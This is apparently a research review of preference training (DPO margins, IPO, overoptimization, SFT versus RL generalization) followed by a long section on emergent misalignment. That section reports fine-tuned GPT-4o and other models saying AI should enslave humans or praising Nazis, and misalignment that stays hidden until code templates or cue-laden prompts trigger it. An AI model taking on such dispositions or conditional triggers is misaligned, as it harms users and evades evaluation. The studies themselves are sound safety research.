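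### A margin with no natural limit

The DPO loss on one comparison depends only on the margin, $m = \beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]$, which is the policy's implied score for the preferred answer minus its score for the rejected one. If every label for a pair favors the same answer, the loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$. This is 0.127 at a margin of 2 and 0.007 at a margin of 5, and it never reaches zero, so training can always lower it by widening the margin. In a simple model, each extra point of margin takes about 2.7 times as many training steps as the one before, but the margin keeps growing.

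Now suppose that only 70% of people prefer the first answer. The correct margin is then $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. A dataset with one label per pair can't reveal this split, because the label could be the same if everyone agreed. If the policy reaches a margin of 5, its average loss on new people's judgments of that pair is 1.51, compared with 0.61 at the correct margin and 0.69 before training. Such disagreement is normal. The InstructGPT labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If every pair had been equally contentious, that rate would imply an 84% majority on each and a correct margin of about 1.65.

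An excessive margin can still produce good answers. If 70% of people prefer one of two answers, always giving that answer satisfies more of them than alternating between the two. One problem is that when each such pair has only one rater, 30% of the pairs are labeled by someone in the minority, and training widens the margin on those pairs just as far in the wrong direction. Another is how much the policy must change to produce any large margin.

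Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that the penalty coefficient $\beta$ can't fix this. This coefficient sets how large a gap in $h$ corresponds to a given margin, but when the labels are unanimous the ideal margin is infinite, so the gap is infinite for any $\beta$. RLHF avoids the problem, almost by accident, because developers regularize the reward model. This keeps its scores finite, so the KL penalty can hold the policy near its starting point. On this account, RLHF works partly because the reward model fits its data imperfectly, a protection DPO lacks.

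Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), gives the gap a finite target:

$$L_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(h(y_w) - h(y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the target is 5 nats, which multiplies the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one by about 148. If the policy exceeds the target, the loss pushes the gap back down. If a share $p$ of raters prefers one of two answers and the rest prefer the other, the best gap shrinks to $(2p-1)/(2\beta)$, compared with $\log(p/(1-p))/\beta$ for DPO.

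| Share preferring the answer | DPO: best gap in $h$ (nats) | IPO: best gap in $h$ (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 8.5 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 22 | 4.0 |
| 99% | 46 | 4.9 |
| 100% | no limit | 5.0 |

The table uses $\beta = 0.1$ for both methods, but this value is a stricter setting for IPO, so the useful comparison is how each column changes as agreement rises. Going from 99% to 100% agreement barely changes IPO's target but removes DPO's limit.

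Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on toy problems with three or four possible answers. With three answers and one comparison for each pair, DPO gave the overall winner all the probability at every penalty strength they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference policy when the penalty was strong. DPO also eliminated any answer that never won a comparison. The second result matters more for language models because most answers appear in a dataset at most once, so a single loss is enough to eliminate an answer.

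This argument describes the result of unlimited training, but real training stops much sooner. A language model also shares its weights across all pairs, so conflicting labels on similar pairs act somewhat like repeated labels on one pair. They limit the margins until the model starts to memorize individual comparisons.

### Why preferred answers can become less likely

The DPO loss constrains the gap in $h$ between two answers but not their absolute probabilities. Suppose training makes the preferred answer 20 times less likely and the rejected one 3,000 times less likely. The gap is about 5 nats, the same as if the preferred answer had become 148 times more likely and the rejected one had not changed. The loss is the same in both cases, but in the first the policy has moved probability from both answers to text that no rater compared.

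Researchers have often seen preferred answers lose probability during DPO. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, attribute this to how the two halves of the loss interact. When the preferred answer is 100 times as likely as the rejected one, taking a small amount of probability from the rejected answer lowers the loss 100 times as fast as adding the same amount to the preferred one. In their account, training gradually shifts to suppressing rejected answers. The two answers usually share many words and patterns, so the preferred answer loses probability too.

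This explanation depends mostly on the fact that language models share parameters across answers, so they can't adjust each answer separately. The imbalance appears only when we measure changes in absolute probability, since a 1% relative change in either answer's probability changes the loss by the same amount. A model that stored a separate score for every answer wouldn't have the problem on a single comparison, because raising the preferred answer's score and lowering the other's always makes the preferred answer more likely.

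Yan and colleagues reproduced the effect in a small network with four prompts and ten possible answers, two of which never appeared in the training comparisons. The preferred answers became more likely at first, then less likely as probability shifted to the two unseen answers. The effect was mildest when the network already gave both the preferred and the rejected answers a fairly high probability. This resembles training on pairs the model has just written, and may help explain why DPO tends to work better on such pairs. To reduce the effect, Yan and colleagues suggest weighting the two halves of the loss differently or adding an SFT loss on the preferred answers. With either method, a stronger correction also weakens the preference signal.

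A fall in the preferred answers' probability isn't necessarily a fault. Rafailov and colleagues, in their 2024 study of overoptimization, point out that developers usually run SFT on the preferred answers before DPO, so those answers resemble samples from the reference policy. Any change to a policy lowers the average log-probability of its old samples by exactly the KL divergence from the old policy to the new one, so some decline is expected. When the researchers plotted the quality of summaries against the size of this decline, quality first rose and then fell.

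The more serious problem is that the comparisons don't determine where the lost probability goes. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible answers and two raters who disagree about the first two. The DPO loss is lowest whenever those two answers are equally likely, assuming they started that way. A policy that gives each of them 50% minimizes the loss, and so does one that gives each 1% and the third answer 98%. No one has judged the third answer, so more training on the same two comparisons can't show whether it is any good.

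They also trained a small recurrent network on a single preference between two paths through a tree of choices. DPO, IPO and a third method all moved substantial probability to paths outside the data. Repeated DPO runs favored different paths, as one would expect if the loss has many equally good solutions. A single comparison is an extreme case, but preference datasets also cover only a tiny fraction of the answers a language model can write.

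### A hump within a single epoch

Rafailov and colleagues were the first to systematically measure how this affects language models. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using 92,000 comparisons and seven penalty strengths. They compared the DPO, IPO and SLiC objectives. SLiC's loss falls to zero once the margin reaches a fixed value. They used GPT-4 Turbo to measure how often each model's summaries beat the ones in the dataset, on 256 prompts held out from training.

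For all three objectives, the win rate rose and then fell as the penalty became looser. With loose penalties, it was highest after about 25% of one epoch (a full pass through the data), or about 23,000 comparisons and 180 updates. It then fell while KL divergence kept rising. They tested only a few points within each epoch, so the true peak could be somewhat earlier or later. A win rate from 256 prompts also has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the overall shape is more reliable than any single difference.

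The decline begins before the end of the first epoch, when the model has seen each comparison at most once. The most familiar cause of overfitting, repeating the same examples, therefore can't explain it. The decline also seems to conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding that a single pass over more comparisons made reward models better. But in RLHF a developer can add comparisons without optimizing the policy any harder, whereas in DPO each new batch both supplies information and pushes the policy further from its starting point. Rafailov and colleagues didn't separate these effects, which would require adding comparisons while holding KL divergence fixed. Their result is evidence against moving the policy too far, but it doesn't show whether more comparisons would help a policy that stayed close to its starting point.

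Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) proved in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* that the generalization error of an RLHF policy shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the amount of training data, so four times the data halves the upper bound on the error. The proof assumes a linear reward model and training data that cover the relevant features. The coverage assumption may fail if the policy drifts toward answers unlike those in the data.

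Comparing the three objectives helps test the argument about unlimited margins. IPO reached lower KL divergence at the same penalty setting and was less prone to overoptimization, and with the largest model it showed little or none. This fits the prediction of Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues. The results for SLiC fit less well, because its loss also stops rewarding wider margins at a finite point, yet it behaved much like DPO. One difference is that IPO penalizes margins that are too wide, whereas SLiC doesn't. In any case, an unlimited margin can't be the only cause of the decline. DPO's penalty also had an effect in practice, since $\beta$ clearly affected how far every kind of policy had moved after one epoch.

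The smallest model moved much further from its starting point than the larger ones did at the same settings, and it overoptimized almost immediately. Across all runs, the formula that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning fit the win rates well. A quadratic curve in the same distance, the shape they found for best-of-*n*, fit about equally well, so the data confirm the hump but don't determine its exact form. Rafailov and colleagues also saw the hump with a different model, Gemma 2 2B, on a dataset of helpful and harmless conversations.

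### Good rankings, worse writing

Developers usually decide when to stop training by watching the loss on held-out data. Rafailov and colleagues found that neither this loss nor accuracy at ranking pairs of summaries predicted win rate well. Only IPO showed a positive relation between accuracy and win rate, and it was weak and arose because larger models were better at both ranking and writing. The researchers calculated these figures on held-out prompts, so memorization of the training pairs can't fully explain why a policy that ranks pairs well may still write poor answers.

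A policy's accuracy and win rate can differ because accuracy measures how well it ranks two summaries that someone else wrote, while the win rate depends on the summaries it writes itself.

Rafailov and colleagues also suggest a mechanism that works one token at a time. The value that a DPO policy implicitly assigns to an unfinished answer depends on its estimates for every possible next token, including tokens that never followed that text in the data. At low $\beta$, the highest estimate dominates. Suppose that ten continuations are equally likely and equally good, but the model overrates one of them by a point. The estimated value of the preceding text rises by 0.16 points when $\beta = 1$ and by 0.77 when $\beta = 0.1$. A loose penalty (low $\beta$) would spread errors about unseen tokens backward through the answer. Rafailov and colleagues did not separately test this interpretation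 of DPO's mathematics.

The policies learned, in part, to write answers of a certain length. For each model, the researchers measured how well an answer's length predicted its implied score. Length explained much more of the score in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the larger ones, and more when the KL penalty was tight. They hypothesize that a model with little capacity, or little freedom to change, relies on the simplest feature that separates good answers from bad ones. If so, a stricter KL penalty makes the policy change less, but a larger share of that change is superficial.

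Even with a correction for length in the objective, the 2.8-billion-parameter model's policy still overoptimized, possibly more than without it. Length is evidently only one of the features DPO can exploit.

### Making several epochs safe

Later work has tried to change the training procedure so that developers can reuse the same comparisons. *Proximal Preference Optimization* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) combines DPO with a technique from proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm that early RLHF systems used. The method saves a copy of the policy before each batch, then takes several training steps on that batch. It limits how much the training objective can improve when an answer's probability changes by more than a set fraction relative to the saved copy. A separate KL penalty restrains total drift from the reference policy.

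A set fraction of 20% is a very tight limit, so each token's probability in a 200-token answer can rise by an average of only about 0.09% per batch. Liu and colleagues use this limit to derive a bound on KL divergence of about 0.05 nats per batch. But the derivation requires every possible answer's probability to stay within range, and the method checks only the answers in the dataset. The policy could respect the limit on both answers in a pair while moving probability among answers that no one compared, which is where the earlier analyses found the problem. The method therefore relies on the additional KL penalty to prevent this.

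They tested this method and a variant on three preference datasets, using GPT-2, GPT-2 Medium and Llama 3.2 1B. Over several epochs, KL divergence grew much less than with DPO, and accuracy on the comparisons was similar or better. The slower growth in KL divergence is encouraging, but the accuracy is weaker evidence because Rafailov and colleagues found that it is barely related to the quality of a policy's outputs. All three models are also small, and in the Pythia experiments overoptimization appeared earliest in small models.

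### Preference training outside its own distribution

All of these experiments tested policies on new prompts of a familiar kind. Experiments on unfamiliar tasks have mostly varied the training method, not the closeness of fit. The early reference point, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023), compared SFT, RLHF and best-of-16 sampling on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. It tested alignment only as helpfulness, not safety.

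The summarization models were trained on Reddit posts and tested on news articles. For instruction following, there were two unfamiliar test sets, one with prompts from various other sources and a harder one whose prompts each had several steps that built on one another. GPT-4 judged the answers. RLHF beat SFT on every test, familiar or not. Best-of-16 beat both at summarization but came second to RLHF at following instructions.

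Results were mixed on whether RLHF also lost less when the task changed. On news articles and the easier set of instructions, the win rates of all three methods fell by similar amounts. RLHF held up much better only on the multi-step instructions. The comparison also depends on whether losses are measured in percentage points or as a share of the original win rate. A drop from 60% to 40% is larger in points than a drop from 30% to 15%, but smaller as a share. In direct contests on the easier set, RLHF's advantage over SFT was about 3.5 percentage points larger than on familiar prompts, even though the win rates described above fell by similar amounts for both methods.

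The summarization results also suggest that the learned preferences carried over well from Reddit to news, and that the decline came from the SFT model. The reward model ranked 75.8% of Reddit pairs correctly and 71.6% of news pairs, but human raters also agreed less on the news pairs, so the reward model may be almost as good on news as on Reddit. Best-of-16, which uses this reward model to choose among the SFT model's summaries, declined exactly as much as SFT did.

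RLHF reduced diversity. Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts and found that the RLHF model's summaries of a given post were much more alike in wording and meaning than the SFT model's. A third measure, how often summaries contradict one another, showed no difference. Even summaries of different posts were slightly more alike after RLHF. A stronger KL penalty, which keeps the model closer to the SFT model, lowered both quality and diversity, which suggests that the loss of diversity was not only a result of moving too far from the SFT model.

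Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, extended this work to safety and to newer methods, again with LLaMA 7B. They trained four models from the same SFT model on the same mixture of ordinary and safety data, one each with PPO, DPO, KTO (which learns from answers labeled good or bad individually) and ORPO (which adds a preference term to the SFT loss and has no reference policy). A larger Llama model judged the answers. Its verdicts matched human annotators' 98.4% of the time on safety, but only 63.2% on conciseness.

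All the methods were about equally factual on familiar instructions, but on unfamiliar ones DPO and KTO did best and SFT did worst. PPO and DPO led on safety, while ORPO's safety dropped sharply on prompts from other datasets. The SFT model is a poor baseline for safety because it had received only the ordinary instruction data. Comparing DPO with ORPO is more informative, because both learned from the same mixture and DPO kept its safe behavior on new prompts much better. The training objective can therefore affect robustness even when the data stay the same. But Janiak and colleagues didn't match the methods on training loss or KL divergence, so ORPO's weakness could come from fitting the comparisons too loosely, too tightly or in a different way.

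### The dispute over imitation and reinforcement learning

People often cite *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) for the broader claim that reinforcement learning generalizes while SFT memorizes. In its experiments with a card game and a visual navigation task, models trained by reinforcement learning handled changed rules and unfamiliar scenes, while models trained by SFT mostly did not. SFT was still necessary first to make the models produce answers in a stable format. These experiments tested reasoning and perception, not alignment. The reward came from checking outcomes, so there was no preference data and no learned reward model to exploit.

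Several later papers, which also tested reasoning, attribute much of the gap to the SFT training data. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, repeated the card game and added Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a grid. They trained models to answer with the words "up", "down", "left" and "right", and tested them on prompts that asked for the numbers 1 to 4 instead. In most cases, success under the new instructions rose briefly during training and then fell to nearly zero.

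To find out what had gone wrong, Lin and colleagues built a version of the test that asked for numbers but still accepted only the original words as correct. The models did almost as well on it as on the original task. They had learned to solve the puzzle but ignored the part of the prompt that never changed. When the researchers replaced the four commands with random words in each training example, SFT models followed new instructions well and remained good at the original task.

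This evidence about tight fitting is unusually clear because it follows the same models through training. Models trained with a fixed prompt could still follow unfamiliar instructions early in training, but lost that ability with further training on the same data. Models trained on the same puzzles with varied prompts did not lose it, so closer fitting made the models brittle only when the data allowed them to ignore the instructions.

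Varied prompts weren't enough for harder puzzles, such as those with larger grids or more boxes. For these, Lin and colleagues needed to train on written-out reasoning as well as answers. Combining varied prompts with this reasoning matched or beat reinforcement learning. However, the reasoning came from a model they had already trained on each task by reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't show that SFT could have performed as well without reinforcement learning.

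Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, examined the role of the amount of data by training Qwen models on mathematics and testing them on twelve other reasoning benchmarks. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on those benchmarks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct solution per problem did as well in mathematics but worse on the other benchmarks. But reinforcement learning had used eight attempted solutions per problem, so it had far more text to learn from.

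Hou and colleagues closed most of the gap by giving SFT as many correct solutions as reinforcement learning had found, about 39,000. When they added the 98,000 or so incorrect attempts, SFT did about as well as reinforcement learning. Surprisingly, then, imitating mostly wrong solutions helped, and they suggest this is because many of them contain sound intermediate steps. Larger datasets also covered more of the rare solution methods, which the models then used on other kinds of problem. SFT did better than reinforcement learning when 90% of the solutions came from the model trained by reinforcement learning and 10% from a larger model. As with Lin and colleagues, most of the best SFT data therefore came from a model that had already been through reinforcement learning.

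Part of the original gap may reflect answer formatting rather than reasoning. After SFT on the larger model's solutions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing would earn about 10% because most questions have ten options. A score that low suggests that the model was no longer giving answers in a form the scoring program could read. The model trained by reinforcement learning scored 45.7%, so this benchmark alone accounts for 3.7 points of the difference between the two models' twelve-test averages. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also attributes the gap to data, in models that handle images as well as text, and proposes to close it by filtering the SFT examples.

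The comparisons of alignment methods may share the weakness that Hou and colleagues identified. Kirk and colleagues started their RLHF model from the SFT model and trained it further on its own scored answers, which also gave it information from the preference comparisons used to train the reward model. Its advantage on unfamiliar tasks therefore reflects more data as well as a different method.

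One remaining argument for reinforcement learning is that it keeps models closer to their starting point than SFT does, with less damage to other abilities. Lin and colleagues cite two earlier studies that found this. If closeness were the main reason for better generalization, holding an SFT model near its starting point should give much of the same benefit. Lin and colleagues tried this on their puzzles with the fixed prompt. It helped with changed instructions, but less than varying the prompts did, and it sometimes made the models slightly worse at the original task and at harder versions of it.

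## What narrow training on harmful examples teaches a model

Researchers also study generalization by training a well-behaved model on harmful examples from one narrow field and measuring how far the bad behavior spreads. Most of these experiments use supervised fine-tuning instead of preference comparisons. They vary how closely the model fits the harmful examples while keeping its original alignment training the same. They are still relevant to tight fitting because they show when a closer fit to narrow data changes a model's behavior more broadly.

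### The insecure-code experiment

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers to 6,000 coding requests. Each answer contained only code, with a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't told about. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code on more than 80% of new coding requests.

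The researchers also asked the original GPT-4o and the fine-tuned model eight open questions that had nothing to do with code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The original never gave a misaligned answer. The fine-tuned model did so about 20% of the time, for example by saying that AI should enslave humans or by praising Nazi ideology. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

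These rates depend heavily on the questions. GPT-4o's rate was 6% on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* adds that the choice of judge and scoring thresholds also affects the rates, and that the usual tests can mistake a loss of ability for misalignment. Rates from different papers are therefore not directly comparable.

A loss of refusals doesn't explain the result. Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests, and those models obeyed such requests without becoming broadly malicious. The insecure-code models typically refused explicit harmful requests but volunteered harmful ideas in answer to innocent ones. This counts against one referee's argument, in the *Peer Review File* that *Nature* published with the paper, that the effect was unsurprising. The referee cited earlier work that had found a single direction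 in models' internal activity that controls refusals on all topics.

### What the control shows about motive

In the best-known control, the model trained on the same insecure code, but the users in the examples explicitly asked for it, for instance, for teaching. This model did not show similar misalignment on the open-ended questions, so insecure code alone can't be the cause. Betley and colleagues suggest that the assistant's apparent intent matters, which the persona selection model also predicts.

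A referee proposed a simpler explanation. The model might learn to associate the bad code with the mention of an educational purpose and behave normally without it. The open questions don't mention such a purpose, so they wouldn't reveal the problem.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found support for this explanation. When they added cues from the training prompts to the test questions, a version of GPT-4.1 trained on the educational examples showed significant misalignment. This suggests that the stated educational purpose had not completely removed the malicious lesson. But they report that the interventions they tested, which included presenting the bad behavior as acceptable, lowered the rate of misalignment even when the cues were present. Apparent motive may therefore have some effect of its own.

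The evidence from a smaller model is mixed. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* compared the two datasets on Qwen2.5-14B. The first training step on insecure code pushed the model slightly more toward misaligned answers than the first step on the same code with an educational purpose. After training, however, models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the educational version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. This is weak evidence against a role for motive, because insecure code barely affects models of this size, but it does suggest that the clear contrast in GPT-4o isn't a general rule.

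### Persona features

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They first showed that fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of incorrect advice, rather than code, also made the model broadly misaligned, whether the advice was about health, law, car maintenance or several other subjects. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

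They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's internal activity as a combination of a few patterns, called features, from a large dictionary. Theirs had 2.1 million features, learned from GPT-4o's activity on pretraining text. They selected 1,000 features whose activity rose strongly after training on bad advice. They tested each feature by steering, which means adding a multiple of it to the model's activity while the model writes, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

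The most powerful feature is called the toxic persona feature because it responds mainly to speech by morally questionable characters. Several others respond to sarcasm. Turning up the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and turning it down in the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers. The increase in its activation also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the main comparison.

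Wang and colleagues explain the spread of misbehavior much as the persona selection model does. They say that training on bad advice strengthens characters learned in pretraining, whose other habits then appear too. But a single bad character doesn't account for all the misbehavior. Steering with the toxic persona feature produced more illegal suggestions but not more factual errors, and no single feature reproduced the mix of misbehavior in any fine-tuned model.

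Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar features in four open models (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026). Steering with one feature at a time produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and returned misaligned models to near their original rates. The researchers searched a million web documents for likely sources of these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

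Training on good data quickly reversed most of the misalignment. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had been trained on insecure code and trained it for 35 more steps, with four good examples per step. Its misalignment score fell to 0.1% with secure code and to 0.5% with correct health advice. After a longer run, the model trained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. Good examples from another field had mainly stopped the bad behavior from spreading beyond code, but had not fully removed the tendency to write insecure code.

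Dubiński and colleagues found that such a repair can also be less complete than it looks. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat. The models could then give aligned answers to the standard questions but misaligned answers to prompts that resembled the coding data.

### Why training favors the broad solution

A model could learn to give bad medical advice and change nothing else. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, investigated why this usually doesn't happen. They showed that the narrow solution exists and that a model can learn it if training also penalizes changes in other domains:

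$$L = L_{\text{bad advice}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{other domains}}$$

The KL term measures how far the model's answers on other subjects have moved from the original model's, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. The penalty in RLHF discourages change on the training prompts, whereas this one discourages change only outside the medical questions the model is being trained on. Soligo and colleagues then compared the narrow solution with the broad one that ordinary fine-tuning produces.

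Their efficiency measure is how well each solution fits the harmful examples for a given size of change to the model's parameters, and the broad solution reached a lower loss. Suppose that one unit of change raises the log-odds of the bad answer by 2 in the broad direction and by 1 in the narrow direction. With a logistic loss, that change brings the loss to 0.13 in the broad direction and 0.31 in the narrow one. As in the earlier example of choosing doctors, gradient descent then relies mostly on the direction with the stronger effect, even though the other could also fit the data.

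Soligo and colleagues measure a solution's stability by how much the loss rises when the weights are disturbed slightly. Near a minimum, a disturbance of size $\epsilon$ raises the loss by about $\tfrac{1}{2}h\epsilon^2$, where $h$ is the curvature in that direction. To use invented figures, if $h$ is 1 for the broad solution and 4 for the narrow one, the same disturbance raises the loss four times as much for the narrow one. They found the broad solution more robust. This could also affect which solution the model has at the end of training, because each training step uses only a small batch of examples and so disturbs the weights a little.

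In these experiments, the general pattern also fits the training data better, so lowering the loss doesn't make what the model learns narrower. This is the reverse of how overfitting is commonly pictured, with a loose fit capturing the general pattern and a tight fit memorizing details. To keep the learned change narrow, the developer has to add information about what should stay the same.

Soligo and colleagues also found that the broad direction has more influence on the model's predictions about pretraining text, which fits the idea that training uses something the model already has. The earlier finding that blocking persona directions during training prevents broad misalignment seems to support the same idea, but *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that the blocked model also failed to learn the narrow bad behavior. The result therefore shows that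 this model needed those directions to learn the bad advice at all, not that it would have found a narrow solution without them.

### Longer training and larger adapters have opposite effects

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tracked training loss and broad misalignment across several models and harmful datasets. In most cases, misalignment rose as the loss on the harmful data fell. They also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice under different learning-rate schedules, hoping some would lead to a less harmful solution. None produced clearly better behavior at a similar or lower loss. This matches the efficiency result, although changing the schedule is a milder intervention than adding an explicit penalty.

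In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) varied how much training could change the model. Most of the experiments described here use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to each weight matrix. The rank of that addition is the number of independent directions in which it can change the matrix. For a 5,000 by 5,000 matrix, a rank-1 addition has 10,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 25 million if training can change the whole matrix.

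After training on insecure code, Qwen2.5-32B gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time with a rank-1 adapter, 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. When training could change every weight, the rate was about 0.3%. The rate of insecure code rose unevenly with rank, so the larger adapters were learning the narrow task. Drake and Eberstadt conclude that a model with little room to change uses a malicious persona as a shortcut to fit the data, while one with more room can learn to write insecure code without the persona.

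The protection depends on the data. Training every weight on bad medical advice made about 22% of answers misaligned, compared with about 1% after good medical advice. Bad medical advice is openly harmful, whereas nothing in the insecure-code answers states a harmful purpose. The pattern across ranks appeared only in the 32-billion-parameter model, and the 7- and 14-billion versions gave misaligned answers no more than about 2% of the time throughout.

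Steering the model away from the persona direction while it trained on bad medical advice backfired, raising misalignment afterward from about 24% to about 50%. Perhaps the weights had learned to compensate for the steering and overshot once it stopped. Whatever the reason, blocking a known bad direction does not always reduce misalignment.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) tested 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. It compared each model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code, because any fine-tuning can weaken alignment somewhat. For example, Zhang and colleagues found that even the highest-rated human answers from a chemistry forum caused some broad misalignment, though less than the lowest-rated ones. Only two of the 12 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, showed broad misalignment in both of two runs. The pretrained-only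 version of DeepSeek-V3.1, which is just as large, showed it in one. Misalignment correlated with model size, at 0.67 for insecure code and 0.90 for reckless medical advice.

They also checked the models throughout a single pass over the data. With insecure code, models had on average learned 93% of the task by the last checkpoint before significant misalignment appeared. Betley and colleagues had also seen coding behavior change before broader behavior did, but doubted that stopping early would work, because performance on the task kept improving as misalignment grew. The two groups disagree mainly about whether the last few percent of task performance matters. With medical advice, by contrast, misalignment appeared after models had learned 39% of the task on average, and no model could reach 90% without becoming misaligned.

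A finding of "no significant misalignment" is also a weak guarantee. When Schreiber and Goldstein used adversarial prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained version, although the early-stopped DeepSeek model did about as well as the copy trained on secure code. Wang and colleagues offer a possible reason. When they trained GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad examples, the toxic persona feature became more active with only 5% bad examples, but misaligned answers didn't appear until the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

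"Tighter" therefore has at least two meanings here, and their effects are sometimes opposite. Training a small adapter more lowers the loss and spreads the bad behavior, while more capacity can let the model fit insecure code without the bad behavior spreading.

### Does the behavior attach to the prompt?

A rival account of the spread, which doesn't involve personas, is that fine-tuning ties bad behavior to features of the training prompts, such as their format or particular tokens, and any other prompt with those features then triggers the behavior too. On this view, a question about ruling the world gets a malicious answer because it shares some of those features.

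The format of the test questions affects how much misalignment a model shows. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on number sequences written by a model that had been told to be evil, with many numbers such as 666 and 911. Misalignment was strongest when they gave the test questions the same structure as the training prompts. Asking models trained on insecure code to answer in a Python template also raised their misalignment, even in models that had seemed unaffected.

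Dubiński and colleagues found a much stronger form of this dependence when they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful chat. When 90% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. The rate rose to 25% when the model was told to answer inside a code template. With the same instruction, the rate was 22% even when only a fifth of the examples were insecure code. The good examples had taught the model to behave well in ordinary chat, and a standard test would have missed the misalignment that appeared with the template.

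Li and colleagues, who reject the persona explanation, measured how similar the original model's internal activity on each of 822 test prompts was to its average activity on the training prompts. After harmful training, the model gave worse answers to prompts that were closer to the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between distance and misbehavior was −0.73, compared with −0.07 before harmful training. Writing the training data as code instead of advice, with the same substance, lowered the rate of misalignment by about half on average.

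Part of that correlation may come from the prompts. In the three advice datasets, the closest test prompts were also the most open-ended, and an open-ended question leaves more room for a malicious answer than a request to translate a sentence. This doesn't explain why Li and colleagues found no such correlation for insecure code. Their distance measure also failed to predict how misbehavior changes when someone paraphrases a prompt or adds random tokens, which it should do if similarity explains the misbehavior. A direction fitted to the misaligned models' own answers predicted these changes better.

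Where the bad behavior spreads seems to depend more on the task than on the topic. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) built 12 datasets by crossing three topics (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarizing). A model trained on bad examples of one task usually misbehaved most on that same task, and changing the topic made less difference. For example, training on bad medical advice affected financial advice more than medical summaries. The effect also doesn't require the special tokens that mark a chat, since Drake and Eberstadt produced it with a plain-text template that had none.

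Li and colleagues also argue that a persona can't be responsible, because a model instructed to be evil misbehaves no matter how far a prompt is from the training data. This argument refutes the idea that fine-tuning replaces the Assistant with a single evil character in every context, but not the persona selection model, in which several characters remain possible and the conversation changes how likely each one is.

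Similarity to the training prompts explains where bad behavior appears but not why it takes forms that were absent from the data. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model answered ordinary questions normally, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. The fishing theme triggered the behavior, but the recipes contained no examples of mistreating a bored traveler. A persona that becomes active in some contexts would explain both where the behavior appeared and the form it took.

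### Fragile alignment, or a disposition that training can move

People who worry about brittleness can point out that a few thousand examples partly undid the results of extensive alignment training. One of the *Nature* referees concluded that alignment is more fragile than researchers had believed. In the original experiment, GPT-4o still gave acceptable or incoherent answers about 80% of the time on the questions chosen to display the effect, but an assistant that recommends crimes in even 6% of its answers would be unusable.

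Fragility could mean that alignment training adds little protection against later harmful training, and the evidence on this is mixed. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never received safety training, and it became about as misaligned as the standard version. But when they used reinforcement learning to reward bad advice, models without safety training became substantially more misaligned than models with it. Betley and colleagues also found more misalignment in a model with only pretraining than in its aligned counterpart, though they advise caution because the test resembled the training data. Alignment training seems to help against some kinds of harmful training and not others.

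Schreiber and Goldstein report that the models that started out best aligned deteriorated most, with a correlation of −0.60. A model that starts at 9 out of 10 can lose more points than one that starts at 6, so this isn't direct evidence that stronger alignment is more brittle. They also didn't train the same model to different degrees of alignment, so the comparison can't show what fitting preference data more tightly would have done.

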